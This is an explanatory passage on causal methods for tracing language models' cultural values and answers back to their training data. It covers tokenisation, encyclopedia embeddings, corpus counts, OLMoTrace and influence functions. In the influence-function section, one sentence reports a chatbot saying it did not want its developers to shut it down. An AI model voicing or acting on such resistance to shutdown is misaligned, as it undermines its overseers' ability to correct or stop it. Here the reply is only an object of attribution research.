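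Tokenization matters for cultural comparisons because languages with less training text usually need more tokens to say the same thing. Suppose a researcher measures a model's values by the probabilities it gives to two answers, "family" and "career". In English, each word is one token and the model gives them equal probability. In another language, the word for "family" takes two tokens, which divides its probability by 2.7. The model would then answer "career" 73% of the time in that language, even if it had learned the same attitudes in both.

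Questionnaires that ask for a number from 1 to 7 should be less vulnerable, since the digits are the same in many languages. Lesci and colleagues tested only English, and their largest model was far smaller than a commercial chatbot, so we don't know how large this penalty is in GPT or ERNIE. Their result does show that researchers need to account for tokenisation, particularly when they measure values through the probabilities of particular words.

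Regression discontinuity might also work for cultural content. The Apertus team's quality filter kept pages above a certain score, and pages just above and just below that threshold should be similar. Researchers could list obscure local customs, each described on only one page that scored near the threshold, and test whether the model answers questions more accurately about the customs whose pages passed. This would be harder for values, because a model's answers about family duty do not depend on a single page.

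### Two encyclopedias in the same language

Comparing two sources in the same language avoids translation and much of the difference in tokenisation. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compares Chinese-language Wikipedia with Baidu Baike, which is run by the company that makes ERNIE. Baidu Baike reviews every edit before publication and requires contributors to register their real names. On sensitive subjects, it accepts only government media as sources. Wikipedia publishes edits immediately, but the Chinese government has repeatedly blocked access to it.

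Their research predates modern chatbots and uses *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent words. A training program gives similar numbers to words that occur in similar contexts. Other researchers had already trained embeddings on each encyclopedia with the same algorithm. Yang and Roberts measured whether words about subjects such as democracy were closer to positive or negative words. They used two lists of positive and negative words, one reflecting themes in Chinese propaganda (stability and prosperity versus chaos and decline) and the other containing general praise and criticism.

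The table shows differences in standard deviations. A negative number means that the subject had less favourable associations in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia.

| Subject | Propaganda themes | General praise and criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Protests and other collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
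| People the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

Most of the differences went in the expected direction, though those close to zero could easily be due to chance. The results for people the party denounces depended entirely on the word list. Yang and Roberts suggest that Baidu Baike contains too little about these people for the embeddings to capture a consistent attitude. Wikipedia was much smaller but had more pages linking to 12 of the 18 people.

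They then tested whether the embeddings affected a practical task by training programs to classify news headlines as positive or negative. The programs were trained on the same labelled headlines and differed only in their embeddings. Both versions were about equally accurate overall but made different mistakes. One program using the Baidu Baike embeddings classified a headline about a wish for Hong Kong to have Taiwan's democracy as negative, whereas the Wikipedia version and the human labellers classified it as positive.

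The Baidu Baike version was more negative about freedom and collective action, and more positive about people the party praises, in all three kinds of program. The differences for the democratic subjects were smallest in the most accurate kind, where the estimate for freedom was −0.04, compared with −0.13 in the simplest. A more accurate program may therefore depend less on the associations it starts with.

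This design removes two of the main rival explanations for differences between chatbots, because the same team trained both sets of embeddings in the same way and neither set went through post-training. The remaining explanations concern the text. Baidu Baike was about 16 times the size of Chinese Wikipedia, and the two had different contributors and subjects. Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they cannot separate censorship from these other differences, partly because censorship also affects who becomes an editor and what editors know.

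Wikipedia is also an imperfect stand-in for an uncensored Baidu Baike. Yang and Roberts cite research by Zhang and Zhu on an earlier block, in 2005, which found that people outside mainland China also contributed less once they lost part of their audience. As with the farms, the comparison has only one unit on each side. The p-values measure how consistent the differences were across words, not how much they would vary if someone trained the embeddings again.

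### Sudden changes in the supply of text

Comparing text from before and after a block could provide a stronger test than comparing two finished encyclopedias. China blocked all of Chinese Wikipedia on 19 May 2015, which Pan and Roberts estimate reduced its traffic by about 3 million page views a day. Researchers could train some models on text added in the years before the block and others on text added afterwards. They could do the same with Korean Wikipedia and calculate the difference-in-differences. This assumes that without the block, attitudes in the two encyclopedias would have changed in parallel.

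The most likely problem is that the block also changed which subjects people wrote about. If contributors on the mainland left and those in Taiwan stayed, the models might differ because the new articles were about Taiwanese railways, even if political attitudes had not changed. Yang and Roberts did not use the timing of the block, and Zhang and Zhu studied contributions, not models. The *Nature* research on state media instead compares 37 countries by press freedom.

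None of the cultural studies discussed above uses the designs below, so how well they would work is partly guesswork. One possible source of variation is publishers blocking AI companies from crawling their websites. Researchers could train models with and without the blocked sites, or compare models from before and after a large publisher opted out. To interpret the result as an effect of the values in the missing text, they would have to assume that this text was otherwise similar to what remained. That is unlikely if newspapers block crawlers while advertisers and government sites allow them, because the corpus would lose much of its news. A better case would be a company that owned many local newspapers and blocked crawlers from all of them on the same day for legal reasons. Even then, copies of their articles might remain on other sites.

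Training data also has a cut-off date, after which the developer stops collecting text. The exact date is often arbitrary, so researchers could compare a model's answers about events from just before and just after it. They would have to assume that the events were otherwise similar and that the model was trained on little text from after the cut-off. The second assumption is doubtful, since post-training often uses newer text. Articles about an event also keep appearing for years, so the corpus may contain little about an event from the week before the cut-off. The design suits sudden events better than values, because a few extra weeks of text are unlikely to change a model's answers about family duty.

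Researchers can take the idea further and train models only on text from before a given year. Such *date-limited models* could help test whether GPT's answers in Lu and colleagues' experiment came from published studies of how Chinese and American people answer psychological tests. A model trained only on text from before 1950 could not have learned about the fish experiment in Hong Kong or any later research like it. If it still gave more interdependent answers in Chinese, published studies would be a much less plausible explanation, though the model could still have learned stereotypes from older travel writing.

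Comparing models whose training texts end in different years is harder. To attribute a difference to changing attitudes, we have to assume that the old and new texts are otherwise alike, and they rarely are. Libraries have preserved and scanned more books and newspapers than private letters, so a difference in the models' values might reflect a change in the kinds of writing that survive. Modern introductions to old books can also add later ideas. If developers use modern examples to teach the model to answer questions, those examples could also supply attitudes that the date limit was supposed to exclude.

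*Instrumental variables* use an outside event that changes the amount of a certain kind of text but has no other route to the outcome. Suppose a developer trains a separate model on each month's web crawl, and in some months a technical fault cuts off part of the web at random. In normal months, family-advice pages make up 3% of the text, and the models recommend the family option 60% of the time. In months with a fault, the figures are 1% and 54%. The estimated effect is

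(60 − 54) / (3 − 1) = 3 points

for each additional percentage point of family-advice text. The calculation gives the right answer only if the fault affected the models' advice solely by removing family-advice pages. If the same servers also hosted news and discussion forums, as they probably would, the estimate would include the effects of losing those too.

Frauen and colleagues cite an instrumental-variable method for correcting bias in the preference judgements used in post-training. Applying the idea to a corpus would require an event that removed one kind of cultural content, left everything else in place, and recurred in many separate months.

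## Do counts of cultural content in a corpus predict what the model says?

Even when no outside event has changed the training text, researchers can count how often a culture's foods, cities or opinions appear in a corpus, then check whether the model's answers follow the counts. Thousands of foods and cities appear in a corpus, so researchers can compare many cases within a single model. But the counts were not assigned at random. Japan may appear more often than Andorra, for example, but it also has more people, more restaurants abroad and more famous dishes.

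Researchers also need the corpus the model was trained on. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compared eight models with public corpora, but only two, both from the OLMo family, had been trained directly on the corpus used for the comparison. For the other six, the paper used the closest public text as a substitute.

### Deciding whether a model memorised a dish

In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and its training corpus, Dolma. They had the model complete prompts about food and clothing for 110 cultures, such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". They collected 300 completions per culture on each topic and used a second language model to pick out the foods and garments.

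Their method, MEMOed, then decides whether the model memorised the link between, say, miso soup and Japan.

1. It finds the documents in Dolma that mention both miso soup and Japan (or "Japanese").
2. It counts a document as evidence of a link in two cases. In the first, the two terms occur within 2,048 tokens of each other, which is as much text as the model processes at once, and the document mentions Japan at least as often as all other cultures combined. In the second, the document mentions Japan less often than that but at least half as often, and the terms are no more than two sentences apart.
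3. It divides the number of these documents by the number of all documents that mention miso soup. The result is Japan's contribution score.
4. It calculates the same score for every other culture for which the model produced miso soup. If Japan's score is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average, miso soup counts as memorised for Japan. If the model produced the item for five cultures or fewer, the culture with the highest score qualifies, as long as that score is above 1/110.

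Many items were not specific to any culture. Li and colleagues call an item *diffuse* if the model produced it for at least half of the cultures, as it did with chicken and jeans. The table shows how common the two kinds of item were.

| Measure | Food | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct items memorised for some culture | 46% | 26% |
| Distinct items that were diffuse | 4% | 11% |
| Average share of responses with memorised items | 4% | 0.8% |
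| Average share of responses with diffuse items | 79% | 91% |

The model could therefore name many specific dishes and garments but rarely did. Results for individual cultures varied widely around these averages. Memorised items made up 42% of the food responses for Mexico and none of those for Trinidad and Tobago.

### What the counts predicted

The model had memorised more items for cultures that appeared in more Dolma documents. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. For a newer version of the model, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.59, but Li and colleagues tested it on only ten cultures, chosen from those with the most and fewest distinct items. Choosing from the extremes tends to inflate a correlation.

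MEMOed may produce part of the main correlation because it uses corpus counts to decide what the model has memorised. Suppose a model assigned foods to cultures at random, and documents about any food mentioned each culture in proportion to that culture's overall frequency in the corpus. Whenever the model named a food for both Mexico and Andorra, Mexico would usually have the higher contribution score. MEMOed would then find more memorised foods for Mexico, although the model had learned nothing about either country's cooking. Researchers could measure this effect by shuffling the model's answers among the cultures and running MEMOed again.

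Li and colleagues checked MEMOed's classifications against human judgement by asking 257 people born in eight of the cultures whether particular items were emblematic of their own culture. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, MEMOed scored 0.85 for clothing and 0.67 for food. This is good evidence that the method finds real associations in the text. It doesn't show that the documents caused the model's answers. Testing that would require retraining the model without them.

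Very frequent items appeared whatever culture the prompt named. Nearly all the diffuse garments occurred in Dolma at least 1,000 times as often as the memorised ones. The larger an item's advantage in frequency, the more cultures the model produced it for, with correlations of 0.52 for food and 0.55 for clothing. Li and colleagues conclude that frequent items overshadow specific ones. But a model with excellent knowledge of Japanese dress might also answer that a Japanese neighbour is wearing a T-shirt. The most frequent garments in the text are also among the most common in life, so we can't tell from the counts whether the model produces a T-shirt merely because the word is frequent or because it is a reasonable guess.

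The model also assigned one culture's items to people from another, such as a kimono to a Korean neighbour. This happened more often with items from cultures that had more documents about food or clothing (0.72 for food and 0.76 for clothing).

### When more text goes with worse performance

A simple explanation for these results is that models do badly on some cultures because the corpus contains too little about them. If so, a model should do better on entities that appear more often in the corpus. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found that this is true only up to a point.

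They compiled 58,086 entities from Arab and Western cultures, such as places, foods and personal names, with the Arabic and English forms of each. They also collected 367 short texts, based on posts on X, in which such entities could occur, and translated them into English. In one test, a model had to pick out the entity from a text. The table shows the percentage that Llama 3.3 70B got right.

| Type of entity | Arab, tested in Arabic | Western, tested in Arabic | Arab, tested in English | Western, tested in English |
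|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Women's names | 63.4 | 77.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| Sports clubs | 68.6 | 79.0 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| Food | 84.1 | 84.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Drinks | 82.7 | 78.2 | 99.1 | 97.7 |

In Arabic, the model recognised Western places and women's names much better than Arab ones, but did better on Arab drinks. In English, most of the gaps nearly disappeared. General weakness in Arabic can't explain the gap for places, since the model got 95.6% of the Western ones right in Arabic.

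The developers of these models have not released their training text, so Naous and Xu then counted how often each entity occurred in mC4, a large multilingual web corpus. The models often did poorly on entities with fewer than ten occurrences and did best on those with roughly 1,000 to 100,000. Accuracy in Arabic fell sharply for entities with more than a million occurrences. Naous and Xu give three related reasons.

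The first is that many Arabic names are also ordinary words. The name of the dish makloube also means "flipped", and Arabic has no capital letters to mark a name. Naous and Xu looked at the 100 most frequent place names for each Arab country. The largest models barely reached 70% accuracy on names with another meaning, but most models were close to 90% on the rest. Western names spelled in Arabic letters rarely have a second meaning. A fill-in-the-blank test in English provides a small check on this explanation. Models also had trouble with some very frequent names there, such as Asia, which is both a woman's name and a continent.

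The way Naous and Xu chose the places may exaggerate this difference. A village named after a common adjective can enter the top 100 because people use the adjective, while a name with no other meaning gets there only if people often write about the place, so some of the ambiguous names may belong to more obscure places. Obscurity probably matters less here than in a quiz, because the models only had to find the name in a text.

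The second reason is that Persian, Urdu and several other languages also use Arabic script. For example, the name of the Moroccan town Ouazzane looks like the Persian word for "weight". Models did worse on Arab places and foods whose names occurred more often in these languages. The effect was smaller for personal names, perhaps because many of them are also names in those languages.

The third is tokenisation. Tokenisers merge frequent strings into single tokens, so the name of a dish and a common adjective with the same spelling can share one token. The models did worse on names that formed a single token than on names split into several, particularly if the single token had another meaning. Models with very large Arabic vocabularies did worse on single-token names than models with medium-sized ones, though these models also differed in other ways. The regression-discontinuity study found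 that a string becomes more probable when it has its own token, but a model can assign a word a high probability and still get its meaning wrong.

### What is left of under-representation

Naous and Xu also tested ARBERT, a model trained only on Arabic. At marking place names in a text, it scored 60 out of 100 on Arab places and 89 on Western ones. An excess of English training text can't explain that gap.

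Under-representation could still be part of the explanation, because Naous and Xu counted strings without separating their meanings. Suppose the string for makloube occurs a million times in the corpus but refers to the dish only 2,000 times. The dish would then be fairly rare in the corpus even though the string is common. To test this, researchers would need to count the two meanings separately and compare dishes that people mention equally often as food.

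Even then, more Arabic text might not solve the problem. If the new text used the string for the dish and the adjective in the same proportions as the old, the model would be trained on more examples of both. More text seems much more likely to help with rare foods that have unambiguous names.

The training data may well be responsible for the gap, since it contains the features of written Arabic that cause the trouble. But the gap can arise without the text expressing a preference for Western culture. A corpus by writers who only praised Arab towns could still produce it if those towns had ambiguous names.

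### Looking at whole datasets

Perhaps broader features of a text matter more than the entities it mentions. *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness* measured features such as vocabulary variety, repetition and similarity between examples in 9 to 13 fine-tuning datasets for each of Arabic, Japanese and Chinese. It combined these measurements into three scores per language, called *principal components*. The experimenters then fine-tuned three models on each dataset and tested them on benchmarks of cultural knowledge, values and norms.

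Some correlations were strong, but no component predicted performance across languages, models and benchmarks. For example, the first component correlated at 0.85 with Llama's score on one Arabic benchmark and at −0.68 with Mistral's score on a Japanese one. With so few datasets and so many comparisons, some strong correlations will occur by chance. For Japanese alone, three components, three models and seven benchmarks give 63 correlations, of which about three would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The researchers call these correlations descriptive.

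Their experiments with subsets give another reason for caution. In Arabic, training examples that scored high on the third component did better than random examples in 9 of 15 comparisons and worse in 2, but low-scoring examples also did better in 8 and worse in 3. If more of what this component measures helped a model learn about culture, we would expect low-scoring examples to do worse than random ones. All of this concerns fine-tuning, so it is only weak evidence about which features of pretraining text matter.

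### How adjustment works

If a known confounder makes a correlation misleading, researchers can compare cases in which the confounder is the same. For example, in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. The OLMo 2 corpus mentions France about 212 million times and Brazil 67 million times, so a model that chose the country mentioned more often would get this wrong. But larger countries generally get more mentions (r = 0.62 between log area and log mentions). A model that always answered correctly would therefore tend to choose the more frequently mentioned country, even if the number of mentions had no influence on its answers.

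The following example uses invented figures for how often a model says that country A is larger than country B.

| Mentions in the corpus | A really is larger | A really is smaller |
|---|---|---|
| A has more | 90% | 20% |
| A has fewer | 80% | 10% |

Suppose A has more mentions in 100 pairs and is larger in 75 of them. In another 100 pairs, A has fewer mentions and is larger in 25. The model chooses A in 72.5% of the first group and 27.5% of the second. Most of this 45-point difference arises because the model often chooses correctly, and A is the right answer more often in the first group. Among pairs with the same right answer, having more mentions raises the rate at which the model chooses A by only 10 points.

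The general formula is

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

where Y is the model's choice, X is whether A has more mentions, and Z is whether A really is larger. The term do(X) means that someone sets X from outside instead of merely observing it. Here A is larger in half of all 200 pairs, so each column gets a weight of one half. The adjusted figures are 55% and 45%, a difference of 10 points.

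Chan and colleagues used a regression to separate the influence of how often each country was mentioned, the order of the two names and the true answer. In small models, mention counts best predicted the answers early in training. Retraining the models on text that mentioned the countries about equally often weakened this early reliance, which confirmed that the counts had a causal role.

### An early causal analysis

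Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to estimate such effects without retraining models on altered text. They studied BERT and similar older models, which fill in a missing word. When BERT completes "Barack Obama was born in", it might ignore "was born in" and choose the place that appears most often in training sentences that mention Obama.

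Elazar and colleagues drew a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow for every influence they assumed, and used a standard algorithm to find which variables to adjust for. To test this shortcut, they adjusted for how often the two names occurred together, in five bands from at most once to more than 1,000 times. They compared each name's most frequent companion with its second most frequent, keeping the rest of the sentence the same. They also included sentences where the usual companion was probably wrong, such as "Paris is not the capital of".

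If a word appeared with the subject more often than any other word, that raised the chance that BERT would predict it by 18.5 percentage points. The effect averaged 17.8 points across 25 versions of BERT trained with different random seeds, with a standard deviation of only 0.6. In untrained models with random weights, it was close to zero. The effect also depended on the kind of fact. In the 25 trained versions, it was about 58 points for a product's manufacturer but almost zero for a person's occupation.

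The repeated runs make it unlikely that the result depended on one seed, and the untrained models show that the effect comes from training. Neither check rules out a confounder that Elazar and colleagues did not measure, because all 25 versions had trained on the same text. For example, the term that appears most often with a name might also appear with it in more varied sentences, and that variety, rather than the count, might explain the predictions. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes they observed every variable that affects both the counts and the predictions, and that nobody can test this assumption.

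### Which variables to leave alone

Adjusting for more variables doesn't always improve an estimate, but some variables do need adjusting for. Suppose we want to know whether more mentions of an Arab town in the training data make a model better at recognising it. Other meanings of the town's name are a confounder, because they inflate the count and make the name harder to recognise as a town. We should adjust for them, or count only the mentions that refer to the town.

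Whether the name has its own token is different because it may be part of how mentions affect the model's performance. If a corpus mentions the town often enough, the tokeniser may give the name its own token, which may change how well the model recognises it. Comparing only names with the same number of tokens would remove this part of the effect. That would be reasonable if we wanted to know what mentions do apart from tokenisation, but it would understate or overstate their total effect.

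If the claim is that attitudes expressed in Chinese text make a model favour the family, topic is a confounder and we should adjust for it. If the claim concerns the effect of everything that Chinese people write, topic is part of the causal path and we should not adjust for it.

### Counting opinions instead of things

The number of times a corpus mentions an entity is a reasonable measure of how much a model could have learned about it, but a poor measure of the values in the text. In Li and colleagues' analysis, documents that mentioned Iran, Saudi Arabia and the hijab had keywords such as "rights", "government" and "politics". An official's defence of compulsory hijab and a protester's attack on it each add one to the count. Both could teach a model to associate the hijab with Iran, but they express opposite attitudes. The count also doesn't show whether the writer is Iranian.

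Researchers can instead count the positions that documents take. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, did this for eight policy issues, including migration and social welfare. They sampled documents from the training data of Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used a language model to label whether each document supported or opposed a policy. The score for each policy was

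(S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. The score is 1 if every document that takes a side supports the policy, and −1 if every one opposes it.

They then asked the models whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires. Varying the wording and repeating each prompt 30 times gave 2,160 answers per statement. The models' positions correlated at 0.88 with the positions in their training data.

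That is more relevant to values than a count of foods, but the correlation compares only eight policy issues, however many answers each model gave. With eight independent points, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.88 runs from about 0.46 to 0.98. The issues may also differ in ways that affect both scores. For instance, both the people who write web pages and those who write or rate example answers in post-training may find it easier to endorse protecting the environment than restricting migration.

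The score also ignores volume, since 90 supporting documents and 10 opposing ones give the same result as 90 million and 10 million. A researcher studying family duty would need to record the balance of opinion, the amount of text and, where possible, who wrote it. They would also need corpora that differ in that balance. Ceron and colleagues found that the balance of opinion was very similar across their pretraining corpora on all eight issues, so they could not test whether a model trained on text with the opposite balance would give different answers.

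## Can a cultural output be traced back to particular documents?

Corpus counts describe the training text as a whole, so they can't explain a particular answer, such as a reply that advises someone to turn down a job abroad and stay near their parents. Several tools are designed to explain individual answers by searching the training data for the documents that influenced them.

Finding text that resembles an answer is different from finding text that changed it. Suppose a model replies that "family always comes first". That phrase probably occurs in thousands of documents, and a search could list them. But if a developer removed them all and retrained the model, it might reply that nothing matters more than family, having learned the attitude from stories that never state it. In the notation used earlier, the effect of a document z is

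the average over s of [Y(d, p, s) − Y(d without z, p, s)]

A search for similar text, like MEMOed's search for documents that mention a dish and a country together, estimates neither term.

### Matching phrases to the training text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step system that compares a reply with the complete training data of the model that wrote it. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, that data contains 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens.

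1. It finds the longest stretches of the reply that occur word for word in the training data. A stretch can't continue past the end of a sentence or break up a word.
2. It multiplies together the overall frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest results, which tend to be long and contain unusual words. It keeps about one stretch for every 20 tokens of the reply.
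3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each of these stretches.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula.

A sorted index of the corpus makes this fast. Tracing a typical reply of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds.

The documents are often only loosely related to the reply. In an early version, a human rater scored relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, giving the top document an average of 1.90 and the top five an average of 1.43. Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the documents as causes of the reply.

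Exact matching can also miss a real source if a few words differ. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming items such as variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens but did much worse than another method on passages of more than 15, because each new name interrupted the match. Paraphrasing would cause the same problem in ordinary prose, and translation would leave almost nothing to match.

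### Tracing moral answers in six languages

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and found that the models' judgements varied with the language. They used OLMoTrace's method to look for links between OLMo-2-32B's replies and training data. They traced 26,382 English replies, 6,072 Chinese replies to a Chinese set of dilemmas, and 970 replies to a multilingual set in the five languages other than English.

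For the English replies, 96.4% of the matched documents came from pretraining, 2.8% from post-training and 0.8% from a stage in between. More than 90% came from a single web crawl. The same crawl supplied 72% to 78% of the matches in Arabic, Hindi and Spanish, about 51% in Chinese and 18% in Russian. A dataset of computer code contributed many of the other Chinese matches, and the later training stages contributed much more in Russian than in English.

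Farid and colleagues point out that the later stages contain more step-by-step explanations, which resemble the replies in style. Such documents could match even if OLMo had learned its Russian moral views from other text, so the matches don't show that it learned them in post-training.

The matched web pages were also usually in the language of the reply, including 97% for English, 89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish. Exact matching makes this almost inevitable, because a Russian sentence can only match a document that contains Russian. If OLMo had learned to weigh consequences from American advice columns and then did so in Russian, the search would still return Russian pages. Farid and colleagues conclude that similar moral reasoning can emerge from different training evidence in each language. That may be true, but the matches can't establish it, because the same English documents could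 have shaped the reasoning in all six languages.

Only about 3% of the English text matched the retrieved documents. On the multilingual dilemmas, the figure ranged from 1.8% in Hindi to 3.9% in Russian. Farid and colleagues interpret these low figures as a sign that the model abstracts from its training data instead of copying it. But they used OLMoTrace's limit on the number of matching stretches, so the percentages leave out other matches. A reply that closely paraphrased a single document could also have very few exact matches.

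About 86% of the matched tokens were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and 1% in its final decision. Farid and colleagues take this as evidence that OLMo did not simply reproduce memorised decisions. However, the split could simply reflect length, because a decision is much shorter than the reasoning that leads to it. In a hypothetical reply with 260 tokens of reasoning, 36 of explanation and 3 of decision, the three parts would contain 87%, 12% and 1% of the matched tokens if they all matched the training data at the same rate.

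A fairer comparison would give the percentage of each part that matched. Even then, a decision of one or two words would be less likely to be matched, because OLMoTrace favors long, unusual stretches of text and such a short decision might occur in millions of documents. Some of the matches also repeated the wording of the prompt or stock phrases such as "Step 1:", which are not evidence about moral attitudes.

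### Estimating what would happen without a document

*Influence functions* address the causal question directly. They estimate how a model's output would change if a document had more or less weight in training, without retraining the model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the formula

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

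where θ stands for all the model's weights and f is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of recommending the family slogan. L(z, θ) is the loss on document z, which measures how badly the model predicts its text.

The gradient of the document's loss, ∇L(z, θ), shows how that loss would change if each weight increased slightly. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. H is the curvature of the average loss over the whole corpus, and measures how sharply that loss rises when the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks changes that would make the model much worse at predicting other documents and allows larger changes that would barely affect those predictions. Multiplying by ∇f(θ) then converts the change in the weights into a change in the output.

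For example, suppose a model has a single weight and the curvature is 6. For small increases in the weight, f rises by 2 per unit and the document's loss falls by 3 per unit. The influence is −2 × (1/6) × (−3) = 1. In a corpus of 1,000 documents, adding a second copy of this document would raise f by about 1/1,000, and removing the original would lower it by the same amount. If the curvature were 60, because the other documents constrained the weight more tightly, both effects would be a tenth as large.

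Real models have too many weights for an exact calculation. With a billion weights, H would have a billion billion entries. Grosse and colleagues approximated the calculation for models with up to 52 billion parameters by treating each layer separately and building its curvature from two much smaller matrices. They included only one type of layer and searched only a fraction of the pretraining text.

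Developers rarely train a model until its loss reaches a minimum, although the influence-function formula assumes they do. Grosse and colleagues therefore used an approximation of the loss's curvature and added a constant to it, a step called damping. With these changes, the estimate describes how the model would respond to a document while staying close to its existing weights and outputs, which may differ from the result of training a new model. They acknowledge that influence functions have matched real retraining poorly.

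Even so, their results suggest that the method can find documents that a keyword search would miss. One test traced a chatbot's reply that it did not want its developers to shut it down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. A method that finds themes instead of words might also find a story about family duty that never uses the phrase "family duty".

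### Checking the estimates by retraining

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two common ways to test attribution methods. Researchers can retrain models on random subsets of the data and check whether a method's scores predict the new models' outputs. They can also check whether the method ranks documents known to support a fact above the rest. This second test takes less compute but doesn't show that those documents affected the model.

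Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, combined retraining with a search for known examples. They removed every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a link between two names, and trained a second model on the rest. For questions that only the original model got right, they estimated which training sentences most influenced its answers. The table shows how many of the ten most influential sentences had the property, using the best of three approximations.

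| Property | Sentences with the property |
|---|---|
| Quantities after "there", as in "There are few cars" | Up to 86% |
| Word order in questions, or words such as "anymore" that need a negative | Up to 51% |
| Agreement, as in "The boy hurt himself" | 30% |
| Facts, after training on public-domain and openly licensed text | Up to 35% |
| Facts, after training on Wikipedia | Up to 26% |

Keyword search found the "himself" sentences perfectly and matched the best influence method on word order in questions, but it did worse on the rest.

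A sentence without the property can still be relevant. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that a model could learn something about "the boy hurt himself" from "the boy hurt his knee". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the most influential sentences mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris but not France. Retraining without the supporting text lowered accuracy on facts with enough support in Wikipedia by only a little, from 20.5% to 17.3%, which suggests that such indirect evidence matters. But some results look like errors of the method. Very short fragments, such as a place name followed by a date, received high scores, which Sindlinger and colleagues blame on how they rescaled the gradients. They also trained only one model per condition, none on more than 5.6 billion tokens.

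Attribution did better in a test with false facts. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for these methods, planted the false facts by altering training examples, for instance by replacing Italy with Canada. It then removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each altered name and retrained the model. The retrained model repeated fewer of the false facts when attribution methods had chosen the examples to remove than when simpler methods had. This success may not carry over to attitudes, because a planted falsehood has few other sources in the training data.

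*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent research showing that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to what happens when researchers actually remove or reweight documents. Influence scores are therefore more useful for choosing which documents to test than for determining what effect those documents had.

### Applying attribution to cultural values

In the fine-tuning experiment mentioned earlier, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024, *The Echoes of Multilinguality*) also tried to trace changes in values to training examples. They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual model, on sentences in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian. The sentences came from the Bible, the Quran and Wikipedia, and had the same meaning in each language. Before and after fine-tuning, the model completed 237 statements based on the World Values Survey in 13 languages, for example by choosing whether interesting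 work was "important" or "unimportant".

Fine-tuning in different languages often changed the same answers, and only 14% of the changes were unique to one fine-tuning language. If the content of the sentences had caused these changes, we might expect the same sentences to be influential in each language. Choenni and colleagues tested this with *TRAK* (2023), a method that compresses the gradients so that attribution takes less computation. They compared the 100 most influential examples for each change and found that less than 5% were translations of each other. They suggest that the sentences' meaning may not be the main reason for the changes.

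The size of the datasets makes this overlap look even smaller. Choenni and colleagues fine-tuned on either 2,000 or 10,000 sentences. If TRAK had picked 100 sentences at random in each language, about 5% would have been translations of each other in the smaller dataset and 1% in the larger one. The observed overlap may therefore be close to chance, either because the content did not matter or because TRAK failed to find the sentences that mattered.

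Other results from Choenni and colleagues also suggest that content was not the main cause. Fine-tuning on 2,000 Wikipedia sentences or news articles changed 7% to 35% of the answers, not much less than the 9% to 43% for religious texts. But they did not retrain the model without its most influential examples, so we don't know whether those examples caused the changes.

Attribution should also allow for text in one language affecting answers in another. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) studied this by training an English model further on Persian text and altering the training data to block other ways of learning each fact. The model could use only a small fraction of its English knowledge when answering in Persian, and facts related to Persian culture transferred less than general facts. This makes it more plausible that a model's knowledge of a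 culture comes mainly from text in that culture's language. It doesn't show the same for values, which could transfer differently.

### When every document has a substitute

Sindlinger and colleagues deliberately chose properties that a filter could isolate and that a model probably learns from particular examples. A cultural tendency probably meets neither condition, because many documents can express the same attitude and substitute for one another.

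Suppose that the percentage of replies recommending the family option depends on n, the number of documents that favour putting family first, according to the invented formula

30 + 50 × n / (n + 10,000)

The first few thousand documents make a large difference, but later ones add less and less. The corpus contains a million of them.

| Documents removed | Replies recommending the family option | Change in percentage points |
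|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 0 |
| 1 | 79.5% | −0.0000005 |
| 10,000 | 79.5% | −0.005 |
| 500,000 | 79.0% | −0.5 |
| 990,000 | 55.0% | −24.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 30.0% | −49.5 |

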